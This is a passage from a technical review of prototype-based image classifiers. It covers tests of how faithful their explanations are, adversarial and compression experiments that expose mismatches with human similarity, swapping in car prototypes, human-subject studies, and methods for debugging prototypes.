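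PRP did less well here than in the deletion test. In a version with a shortened ResNet-50, recovery took 72.8% of the pixels with receptive-field maps, 97.8% with enlarged maps and 100% with PRP. With a shortened ResNet-18, PRP's 25.4% was far better than the 96.8% for enlarged maps but worse than the 4.1% for receptive-field maps. PRP is probably an improvement for many networks, but neither test justifies using it as the standard for judging the other methods.

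### Dividing a distance among the pixels

Wolf and colleagues keep the large receptive field and try to measure each pixel's part in the result. Their method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Imagine revealing a photograph one pixel at a time, with a fixed baseline value in place of every hidden pixel. A pixel's Shapley value is the change in the prototype's distance when that pixel appears, averaged over all possible orders. The values $\psi_i$ add up exactly to the total change:

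$$\sum_i \psi_i = d^2(\text{whole image}) - d^2(\text{baseline})$$

An enlarged map lacks this property, because the distance is computed for a single latent patch, while the map spreads values from all 49 patches over the picture.

The number of possible subsets doubles with every pixel, so an exact calculation is infeasible. ProtoPFaith approximates it by representing all subsets of a given size by a mean and a variance and passing these through the network. Even so, one image takes about 90 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The network also has to be modified, so Wolf and colleagues remove the logarithm from the similarity score, which makes the class totals linear in the distances, and limit the latent values with a function whose mean and variance they can calculate.

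The maps were tested by removing pixels from each prototype's own training image, where the distance to the prototype starts at zero, in the order each map ranked them. On birds, dogs and chest X-rays, a summary measure of the increase in distance was more than a thousand times as large with ProtoPFaith's ranking as with the enlarged map's.

That is a far bigger gap than Xu-Darme and colleagues found between enlarged maps and PRP. The difference in measures probably explains part of it. Raising the squared distance from 0 to only 0.001 lowers ProtoPNet's logarithmic score by about a quarter, so a test based on that score would count very small changes in distance in an enlarged map's favor.

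ProtoPFaith's maps spread over most of the image, showing the outlines of the bird and large areas of background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes depend on most of the image and that no crop can represent them. They acknowledge that their maps are harder to interpret. But on the X-rays, ProtoPNet's boxes for the prototypes lay almost entirely in the background, while ProtoPFaith highlighted parts of the lungs, which a doctor can assess.

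A network can also be designed so that the pixel contributions add up exactly to each feature's activation. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this by using layers without constant terms, so that for any given image the whole computation reduces to a weighted sum of its pixels. This requires a special backbone, and the features are learned concepts, not prototypes in ProtoPNet's sense.

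### Keeping the parts apart

The problem is worse in vision transformers. These networks divide an image into small square patches, and attention lets every patch draw on all the others from the first layer. Removing the backbone's later layers therefore doesn't stop distant parts of the image from influencing a patch's representation.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much existing networks depend on this mixing. They had five transformers that explain their decisions by parts or prototypes process each highlighted region alone. On the bird images, a ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone fell from 82.9% accuracy to 42.6%. PDiscoFormer, which discovers object parts by itself, fell from 88.8% to 55.9%, and ProtoViT fell from 82.5% to 0.7%, which is close to guessing.

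A network trained only on whole images may fail on isolated regions simply because they are unfamiliar. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore also retrained the last layers on isolated regions. PDiscoFormer's accuracy recovered to 85.1%, so most of its earlier drop probably came from unfamiliar inputs. ProtoPNet reached only 54.3% and ProtoViT 15.4%, which suggests that their highlighted regions contain too little information for the task.

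Another test replaced a part's pixels with a plain colour, blur or noise. The five networks' evidence for that part was still between 62% and 108% of the original. Removing all the other parts instead changed between 8% and 52% of the evidence.

Their own network, IsoPartFormer, represents a bird as a graph of isolated parts. It finds up to six parts without labels and passes each one through the transformer separately, so attention works only within that part. It then compares the resulting vector with each species' prototype for the same part. Some evidence lies in combinations, such as a dark head with a pale breast, so the network also processes each of the 15 pairs and gives every pair its own prototype. The total for a species is the sum of its part and pair terms.

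Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether the parts of an image were isolated from one another by replacing one part with the same part from an image of another class. On the datasets of similar classes, such as bird species or car models, the replaced part's term favoured the new part's class in 57% to 80% of cases and the image's original class in at most 0.5%. The terms of the other parts changed by no more than 0.044.

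They also removed parts from 200 bird images and compared each removal's effect on the prediction with the contribution the network had reported for that part. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other networks. In a simpler version of their network with a frozen backbone, isolation alone raised their measure of this agreement from 0.53 to 0.85. This is good evidence that the mixing was the main cause of the mismatch.

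Isolation lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars, compared with the same network using full attention. The larger version still reaches 91.9% on birds. This backbone is much stronger than PixPNet's, so the two designs' accuracies do not fairly compare isolation with small receptive fields.

Finding the parts is a potential weak point in any such design. *ProtoMask* (2025), which uses segmentation masks to confine each prototype to one part of an object, reports problems with mask quality. IsoPartFormer's guarantee applies only after the model has divided the bird into parts, which it does using features of the whole photograph. The model also weights each part's similarity by the share of the bird that the part covers. A change elsewhere in the image could therefore alter a part's contribution by moving the part's boundary.

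## Does closeness in latent space mean likeness to a person?

Even when a box encloses the right pixels, an explanation works only if the network's measure of similarity matches the user's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues state that ProtoPNet needs to score two image patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a human.

Their argument starts from how people explain classifications to each other. Saying that a bird's head resembles a clay-coloured sparrow's helps a listener only if the listener finds the two heads alike for the same reasons as the speaker. If ProtoPNet matches them for different reasons than the user would, the user would have to find those reasons in the latent vectors, which nobody can read.

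The equivalence requires the same verdict but, unlike this argument, not the same reasons. A network that matched pelicans by colour could satisfy it even if users matched them by shape. It is still stricter than any practical system needs, since even two people would disagree about some pairs of patches. A more realistic standard is agreement on nearly all the images that users will see.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested each direction of the equivalence on the bird photographs, using ProtoPNets with three different backbones.

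### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

If a high score implies likeness, a prototype of a head should not match a stomach. The experiment starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. An algorithm then searches for faint noise that moves the match elsewhere. Let $S$ be the grid positions where the prototype matched originally, $T$ the target positions, and $s_t$ the similarity at position $t$. The algorithm looks for the noise $\delta$ that maximises

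$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} s_t(x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} s_t(x+\delta), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

The limit keeps every colour value of every pixel within 8 of its original on the usual scale from 0 to 255. That is about 3% of the range, and people don't notice the difference. The algorithm takes 40 small steps and alters only the patches that matter for the two sets of positions.

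In one example, the head prototype scored higher on the bird's stomach than it had on the head. The network still predicted the correct species in all the examples, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Hoffmann and colleagues present this as a test of one direction, but the noise can break the link between closeness in latent space and visual likeness in both directions. The stomach gets a high similarity score although it still looks like a stomach, and the algorithm also lowers the score of a head that looks unchanged.

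To measure how often the method works, they tried to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs. A photograph counted as a success if at least one of the five ended up scoring higher at the target than at its original position. The method succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This criterion is generous, because one success in five is enough and the new position need not be on a different body part. Even so, the rates leave little doubt that ProtoPNet's matches are easy to move.

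### Scores that depend on image compression

In the other direction, patches that look alike to a person should get similar scores. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint traces in the picture. They heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. Something similar could happen by accident when a dataset combines images from several sources.

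They then took compressed test photographs of these species, recorded the score of the best-matching prototype, and repeated the measurement on the uncompressed originals. In the examples they show, the score was much lower on the originals, although the two versions look almost the same. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the scores had not all fallen by the same factor.

The accuracies show how much these networks relied on compression. The table also includes networks trained with a remedy, which compressed each training image with 50% probability regardless of species. In the "compressed" columns, the test photographs of the 100 chosen species are compressed.

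| Backbone | 100 species compressed in training: compressed test | Same networks: original test | Random compression in training: compressed test | Same networks: original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 74.6% | 76.3% |

The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 chosen species, which make up about half of the images, so an overall drop of 31 to 36 points means that accuracy on those species fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. On the compressed test set, the networks were also more accurate than ProtoPNets with ordinary training, which reached 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4%. They probably did better because detecting compression rules out half of the species.

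Any image classifier could have learned the same shortcut, which was useful given these training data. But ProtoPNet's explanation would have shown a user two similar heads with a high score, and no sign that the score depended on compression.

### Don't all neural networks have these weaknesses?

Researchers already knew that small amounts of calculated noise can fool neural networks and that compression can confuse them, so these results may not be specific to prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that both weaknesses were known, but say their effect on an explanation is new. They don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful, and they describe their paper as a call for caution. They worry most about medical imaging. A match between a stomach and a head is obviously wrong, but a doctor who hopes to learn about a disease from the network's matches may not recognise a wrong one.

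This reply seems right, because ProtoPNet's explanation consists of its internal similarities, whereas an ordinary classifier's similarities aren't presented as reasons. However, the experiments don't show that built-in explanations are easier to manipulate than post-hoc ones. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) cites many similar attacks on saliency maps and other post-hoc methods.

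The noise experiment shows that the network's judgment of similarity can differ from a person's, but not that this happens on typical photographs, because noise of this kind doesn't arise by chance. Hoffmann and colleagues write that ProtoPNets usually make understandable decisions. The compression experiment matters more in practice because it doesn't require an attacker.

They tried a remedy for each problem. They countered the noise with adversarial training, which adds such noise to the training images so that the network learns to classify them correctly. The noise then succeeded in moving a match 34.0% of the time with ResNet-18, down from 99.5%, and 27.0% of the time with ResNet-34, down from 93.0%. But accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8% respectively, a loss few users would accept.

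Random compression reduced accuracy much less. On the original photographs, accuracy fell by about two points with ResNet-34 and by almost nothing with the other backbones. The similarity scores also varied less with compression, though they still changed somewhat. However, whoever trains the network has to guess in advance which misleading clue it might learn. Random compression would not, for example, stop a network from learning to recognise a particular hospital's scanner.

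Schlinge and colleagues point to later work that can certify the robustness of nearest-prototype classifiers. But a guarantee that noise cannot change the prediction would not rule out a head prototype matching a stomach, because the prediction stayed correct in that case.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They used ProtoViT, a prototype-based network with a transformer backbone. Each prototype consists of up to four small patches, and the prototype's score is the sum of the patches' cosine similarities, so the maximum is 4. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT normally copies its prototypes from photographs of the right species by projection.

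After training ProtoViT on birds, the researchers replaced every prototype with the nearest match from a collection of car photographs, then fine-tuned the network to correct the resulting errors. In a cruder method, they used car photographs in the projection step and assigned them to bird species at random. For comparison, they took prototypes from 13 bird species not in the dataset. All accuracies in the table are for the usual bird photographs.

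| Backbone | Normal bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds, matched | Cars, matched | Cars, assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% |

With matched car prototypes, the CaiT backbone lost only 1.5 points, and car prototypes worked as well as those of unfamiliar birds. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest network, lost 6.7 points. But the explanations were absurd. For a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important evidence was the similarity between its eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4.

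This is strong evidence that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its prototypes make sense to people. A prototype's effect depends on where its vector lies in latent space, not on which photograph the vector came from. The backbone had already learned to separate the species, so a car vector close to the original prototype could take over much of its role. The network can probably identify a species from an image's distances to the 2,000 car vectors, even if the image looks nothing like a car, much as a ship's crew can determine its position from the distances to a few lighthouses.

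The car-based network's score sheet is still faithful to the last step of the computation, and its only failure is that a person can't understand the comparison it shows.

The choice of car patches mattered, since scores were 9 to 16 points lower when patches were assigned at random. Some matches also have a visible basis. For example, black wings match black car doors, and blue birds match blue cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading much into such pairs, because people easily find a resemblance once they look for one. They add that the same bias affects how people interpret normal prototypes.

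The experiment doesn't show that normally trained networks have absurd prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the model and deliberately replaced its prototypes, whereas normal projection considers only patches from the right species. Many users would notice a car in the explanation, although Baniecki and Biecek point out that this is harder when the crops are small. A bird patch that matches for a reason nobody can see would be harder to detect than a car. The results show that high accuracy would not rule out such matches, but they don't show how common these matches are.

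Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype-based networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a network's design doesn't guarantee that people can interpret its prototypes, so researchers have to test this for each network. The paper also shows that someone who controls a network's training can plant hidden triggers that change its predictions on medical images while the explanations still look plausible.

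### Consistency and stability scores

Manipulated examples show what can go wrong, but not how often prototypes behave sensibly. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) therefore propose two scores that cover all of a network's prototypes. Both use the bird dataset's labels for the positions of 15 body parts, such as the breast, an eye or a leg.

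For each prototype and each test photograph of its species, they draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the peak of the enlarged activation map and record which labelled parts lie inside. Let $a_{ji}$ be the share of photographs in which part $i$ lies in the box of prototype $j$. A prototype is consistent if some part is in its box at least 80% of the time, and the consistency score is the share of consistent prototypes among all $M$:

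$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\max_i a_{ji} \ge 0.8\big]$$

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs. A prototype whose box contains the beak in 25 of them (83%) is consistent, but one whose box contains it in 23 (77%) would not count at all.

A prototype's stability score is the share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts before and after random noise is added. The network's score is the average over all prototypes.

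Across five backbones, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%, and its stability from 53.8% to 60.4%. The low consistency means that most of its prototypes did not stay with one body part, even within a single species. Unlike the head-on-stomach experiment, the stability test did not use an algorithm to search for harmful noise, but the matched parts still changed in about four cases out of ten.

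Huang and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch between latent similarity and human judgement to how ProtoPNet is trained. For example, the wings of a chipping sparrow and a field sparrow look almost the same to a person. But a match with another species' prototype counts against the correct species, so training penalises the network for placing a field sparrow's wing close to a prototype of a chipping sparrow's wing.

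Their own network counts each prototype only towards its own species. With a ResNet-34 backbone, this raised the average number of other species' prototypes close to each prototype from 3.9 to 8.5. Another change makes the deep layers preserve more of the early layers' spatial layout. Together, the two changes raised consistency from 52.9% to 70.6%. Most of the improvement over ProtoPNet's 15.1% had already come from a different similarity function, a penalty on similar prototypes and new training settings.

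The next table combines these results with more recent ones from *OPAL*. The first four rows use a ResNet-152 backbone and the others do not, so some of the differences may come from the backbones.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 16.4% | 23.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| ProtoPool | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 62.1% | 70.8% |
| PIP-Net | 49.8% | 89.7% |
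| OPAL | 50.5% | 75.9% |
| LucidPPN | 71.2% | 66.3% |

*OPAL* suggests that LucidPPN's high consistency may come from the separate network that outlines body parts while LucidPPN is trained. Tomczyk and colleagues report that IsoPartFormer, their network that processes each part in isolation, finds more consistent and stable parts than its competitors do. But their main model uses a much larger backbone than the networks in the table.

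These scores have improved a great deal since ProtoPNet, but they only partly test whether closeness in latent space means likeness to a person. Neither score uses the picture that illustrates the prototype, so a prototype illustrated by a headlight would count as perfectly consistent if it matched the eye in every photograph of a least auklet. The scores also don't show whether a match depends on colour or shape.

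The size of the box also makes the test fairly lenient. The box covers about 10% of a standard photograph, so it can contain several labelled points on the head, and a prototype that moves between the eye and the beak may still pass. The box's position comes from the enlarged activation map, which can be in the wrong place.

Huang and colleagues also found that networks with higher scores tend to be more accurate, which they see as a sign that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. That is plausible for consistency as they define it, since a prototype that reliably finds the beak gives the classifier a reliable measurement. But the car prototypes show that a network can be accurate even when the pictures of its prototypes aren't meaningful.

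Elhadri and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate these explanations. They also cite a study in which people's judgments of similarity clearly differed from the similarity the networks computed.

### Training on altered copies of the same patch

PIP-Net is trained to bring similarity in latent space closer to similarity as people see it. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, describes each channel of the output grid of PIP-Net's backbone as one prototype, which gives 768 prototypes with a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone. As in OPAL, a softmax makes the prototypes compete for each patch, and each prototype's score is its maximum over the grid.

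Before learning the classes, PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image. The alterations may, for example, shift the picture or change its brightness, but a person would still recognise the same parts. Let $z'_i$ and $z''_i$ be the lists of prototype values for the same patch $i$ in the two copies. Baniecki and Biecek give the alignment loss as

$$L_A = -\sum_i \log\,(z'_i \cdot z''_i)$$

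Suppose there are three prototypes. If both copies of a patch have the values (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the product is 0.815 and the loss is 0.20. If the second copy has (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) instead, the product is 0.0925 and the loss rises to 2.38. The loss reaches zero only when both copies belong entirely to the same prototype.

The network could achieve this by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype. A second loss prevents that:

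$$L_U = -\sum_k \log \tanh\Big(\sum_{x} p_k(x)\Big)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the score of prototype $k$ for image $x$, and the inner sum covers a small batch of images. If a prototype hardly appears in the batch, the hyperbolic tangent is close to zero and the penalty becomes very large. The network therefore has to use all the prototypes during training.

With the alignment loss, patches that look alike to a person should match the same prototype, at least if they differ only by the kinds of alteration used in training. The compression experiment tested this property. The loss does much less to ensure that patches matching the same prototype look alike. Two patches that look different can share a prototype without raising the loss, as long as each still matches that prototype when altered.

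PIP-Net has the highest stability in the table above, at 89.7%, but its training rewards almost exactly what that score measures. Its consistency is only 49.8%, so about half of its prototypes don't consistently match one body part. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which presents an interactive extension of PIP-Net, reports that users often find prototypes that mix several visual concepts, such as throats and heads of different colours.

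The agreement with human judgment may also be limited to the alterations used in training. When Pach and colleagues shifted the hues of the bird photographs, PIP-Net's accuracy fell by 31 points, although people would still have recognised the same parts.

Results from medicine are mixed. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net for ankle fractures whose prototypes correspond to fracture types that doctors distinguish. Another PIP-Net, trained to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, learned a prototype for coloured patches that appear only in images of benign lesions. The network relies on a shortcut, but the crops that match the prototype do look alike to a person. They all show coloured patches, so a user can spot the shortcut.

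Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that the car-prototype swap doesn't work on PIP-Net, because it has no projection step. But they could not reproduce its advertised ability to abstain when an image contains none of its prototypes. They gave bird photographs to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. The networks accepted about 65% of the birds as the kind of image they had been trained on, and never abstained. A match with one of their prototypes is therefore weak evidence that an image shows anything like the prototype's example patches.

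## Do these explanations help people judge a prediction?

Consistency and stability scores evaluate prototypes without testing whether people can use them. Studies with human participants variously measure whether people like an explanation, can predict the network's answer from it, or can use it to notice that the answer is wrong. A doctor deciding whether to accept a prediction mostly needs to notice errors, and an explanation can do well on the first two measures without helping with that.

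### Do prototypes and matches make sense to people?

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili compared six prototype-based networks on birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. One network, SPARROW, is a ProtoPNet variant with extra losses that make prototypes narrower and more distinct. They used ACE as a baseline, which collects recurring image patches but does not classify images. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had passed a qualification test.

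In one task, participants saw two highlighted prototypes from different methods and chose the one that showed a relevant, identifying part of the subject. They could also answer "both" or "none". In a similar task, they saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region it had matched in a new image, and judged which regions were conceptually close. In a third task, used for five of the networks, they guessed the network's answer.

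| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted | Answer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Participants accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches, so a sensible-looking prototype doesn't guarantee sensible matches.

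The low figures for matches may be somewhat too low, because the instructions asked for the pair that was closer "than the other pair", which could have led people to choose only one when both were fairly similar. Davoodi and colleagues also outlined the area where the activation map was strongest instead of drawing ProtoPNet's box, because a box can include part of the bird even when the map highlights the background. The outline is probably better, but it still depends on the map, which can highlight the wrong place.

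A network can be accurate without good matches. With only one prototype for each of seven classes of animal, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy, although its prototypes looked very different from the image regions they matched. This is possible because an image only has to be closer to the right class's prototype than to the other six, even if it is far from all of them.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) introduced *HIVE*, a set of tasks for testing visual explanations on people, and used it in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. They compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree, the two were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

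The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Its scores are not comparable across images, so Kim and colleagues used rank correlations, where a negative value indicates agreement. They found −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, neither statistically significant. But the p-values are consistent with a calculation on only ten data points, presumably one for each of the ten prototypes shown, and a test that small could easily miss a moderate correlation such as −0.52.

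### Predicting the network's answer

Participants in the guessing task saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for an image, each with its matched region, its confidence relative to the top prototype, and a number standing for its class. They guessed ProtoPNet's prediction correctly 96.0% of the time, even though participants in the other task accepted only 40.4% of its matches.

These results are compatible because people could guess the answer without the pictures. If seven of the ten rows have the number 12, then 12 is a good guess. The task mainly shows that people can follow the last step of the computation, which nobody disputed. ProtoPool did badly because each of its prototypes came with three class numbers.

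The task also left out the hardest cases. Davoodi and colleagues used only images for which the ten prototypes alone led to the same answer as the full network. On the bird images, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the figure to 39%.

In HIVE's "distinction" task, participants saw one photograph with explanations for four candidate species and chose the species they thought was correct. They saw no species names or similarity scores, so they had to rely on the pictures. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree, and 71.2% with GradCAM, a common kind of saliency map.

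For the two prototype-based networks, Kim and colleagues used only correctly classified photographs in this task. The correct species was therefore always the network's answer, so the task measures how well people can predict that answer, although the paper presents it as a test of telling right predictions from wrong ones. For GradCAM they also used misclassified photographs, and performance on those fell to 26.4%. There is no equivalent figure for ProtoPNet, so GradCAM's higher score doesn't mean that it is better for finding errors.

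Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides the scores, whereas ProtoPNet ranks them all together. They describe the network fairly, but HIVE has to hide the scores to test whether the image crops themselves help people. In the similar two-option studies of ProtoConcepts and LucidPPN described earlier, participants were right at most about two thirds of the time. People seem to get some information from the crops, but much less than from the scores.

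Some recent studies collect people's opinions and predictions separately. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people rated how consistently a prototype's example images showed one visual feature, and also predicted which of four regions in a new image the model would match to that prototype. In *ProDG* (2026), participants rated visual similarity and chose between two explanations for an image, one based on the most strongly activated classes and the other on random classes. Rejecting a random class is probably much easier than distinguishing between similar classes, such as two woodpecker species.

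### Catching wrong predictions

HIVE's "agreement" task comes closest to deciding whether to trust a prediction. Participants saw one prediction with its explanation, again without the species name, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. The table gives the results for birds. BagNet, like GradCAM, produces a heat map, but it builds its prediction from evidence in small image regions.

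| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

ProtoPNet did best of the four, but participants still believed more than half of its wrong predictions. If a network is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts every prediction will judge 80% of them correctly, while one who judges as these participants did will judge only 68% correctly. The explanations are still somewhat informative, because about 30% of the predictions the second user rejects will be wrong, compared with 20% of all predictions. But that user will also reject many correct predictions.

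The tree structure doesn't seem to explain ProtoTree's poor result, because people answered 86.5% of the questions correctly when Kim and colleagues tested them on a simple decision tree. In another version of the study, participants had to find the first step of ProtoTree's path that they disagreed with, and they did no better than chance at judging the prediction.

*EPIC* (2025), which presents a method for explaining already trained classifiers with prototypes, also reports that participants tended to accept correct predictions but had trouble identifying incorrect ones.

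*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a program that drives a simulated racing car. It compares two groups of 25 people. One group saw prototypical situations for each of the program's actions, and the other saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the program would fail, without raising their overall confidence. Laypeople may find these prototypes easier to use than those of a bird classifier, because anyone can see that a car is approaching a bend.

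People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. HIVE's participants rated their understanding at 3.7 out of 5 before the task and 3.8 after it, then lowered it to 3.5 when they saw their results. They also valued the explanations enough that, on average, they would switch to a network without them only if it was 6.2 points more accurate in a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points in a high-risk use such as driving.

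Experts might do better than these participants. A birdwatcher may see at once that two streaked breasts belong to different species, and Kim and colleagues say they would ideally run a study with bird experts. Elhadri and colleagues note that researchers consider testing with domain experts on real tasks the best way to assess explanations, but rarely do it because of the cost.

### Looking for a resemblance

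Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. ProtoPNet's format seems to encourage this bias. A viewer who is shown two crops side by side and told that they match starts looking for something they share, and two crops of birds nearly always share something, such as a dark eye or a brown wing. The viewer can't test the match from a single pair, because that requires checking whether crops from other species fit equally well. Even some of the car prototypes in Baniecki and Biecek's bird classifier visibly resemble the birds.

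Bias is probably only part of the explanation. Bird classifiers tend to confuse species that look alike, so the prototypes of the wrong species may resemble the photograph closely enough that an unbiased viewer would accept the match too. The agreement task also had no group without explanations, since people with neither a species name nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge. It therefore can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations and how much from a general readiness to believe the computer.

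The distinction task shows several candidate species together, which should reduce the bias because the viewer has to compare resemblances instead of just finding one.

### Marking prototypes that rest on irrelevant cues

Judging a prototype can be much easier than judging a prediction. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch contains only sky. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, use such judgments to correct a trained ProtoPNet. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds:

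1. For each prototype, the program retrieves the training images that activate it most, usually five.
2. A user marks highlighted patches that show an irrelevant cue, and can also mark especially good ones.
3. The program cuts out the marked patches and passes them through the backbone, which gives a set of forbidden vectors $F_y$ and a set of approved vectors $V_y$ for each class $y$.
4. Further training adjusts the whole network with two extra losses, and the next round begins. The process ends when the user finds no more irrelevant cues.

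With $n$ classes, and $s(p, f)$ for the similarity between a prototype and a marked patch, the extra losses are

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p \in P_y,\ f \in F_y} s(p, f)$$

$$L_{\text{remember}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\ \min_{p \in P_y,\ v \in V_y} s(p, v)$$

The forgetting loss penalises the strongest match between a class's prototypes and its forbidden patches. It still applies during later training, so the network can't simply relearn the same cue. The remembering loss strengthens the weakest match between the class's prototypes and its approved patches. As written, it pulls all of the prototypes towards all of the approved patches, which could make the prototypes more alike.

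Bontempelli and colleagues tested laypeople on five bird species for which ProtoPNet relied heavily on the background. In each round, ten new participants said whether each patch covered part of the bird or only background. They needed about six seconds per image and agreed with each other 96% of the time. The first network had learned branches as prototypes for two species and the sky for another. After the first correction, it mostly avoided these but began to use the sea for one species, so participants had to forbid that too. After the second correction, participants accepted all the prototypes.

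The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Two species gained 0.26 each, while another gained only 0.01. These species were among the worst affected by their backgrounds, so the gain would probably be smaller on the full dataset.

When the task was to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still low. The feedback came from within the researchers' own laboratory. The relevance of a patch of lung is also much harder to judge than that of a patch of sky.

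*Personalized Interpretability* describes a less drastic correction for prototypes that mix several features. Users sort a prototype's patches into two groups, the network splits the prototype to match, and the users say whether the new prototypes are more consistent. Their answers measure whether they prefer the new prototypes, not whether they can use them to judge predictions.

### Editing without retraining

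ProtoPDebug must retrain the network after each round. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* presents a faster method, Proto-RSet, which searches among many nearly equally good networks for one that satisfies the user. The networks share the same backbone and prototypes and differ only in their last-layer weights.

Let $w^*$ be the weights with the lowest training loss $\ell(w^*)$, and let $\theta$ be the highest loss allowed, usually 10% above the minimum. Near $w^*$, the loss is approximately quadratic, so the acceptable weights satisfy

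$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\,(w - w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how fast the loss rises in each direction. These weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with $w^*$ at its centre. To remove prototype $j$, Proto-RSet takes the slice of the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$, which is again an ellipsoid. The other weights can change to compensate. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another. If the slice is empty, the program warns the user that the network can't do without that prototype.

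Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs with coloured squares, a different colour for each of 100 species. The validation photographs had no squares. They asked people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. They excluded 20 of the 51 participants for finding too few of these prototypes or removing too many unrelated ones, and used each method to apply the other 31 participants' choices.

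| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Setting the weights to zero | about 0 minutes | −6.4 points |
| Penalising the weights and refitting the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |

ProtoPDebug's results had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet, so ProtoPDebug lost a lot of accuracy with some participants' choices. However, removing the faulty prototypes with Proto-RSet did not make the network more accurate on normal photographs. This may be because the backbone doesn't change, so other prototypes can still carry information about the squares, as they did in the stop-sign experiment described earlier.

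The participants also disagreed about what to remove, even though the fault was a brightly coloured square. Donnelly and colleagues had counted 27 clear cases among the 1,509 prototypes, but participants removed 81 on average, with a standard deviation of 45.

### When people dislike a useful prototype

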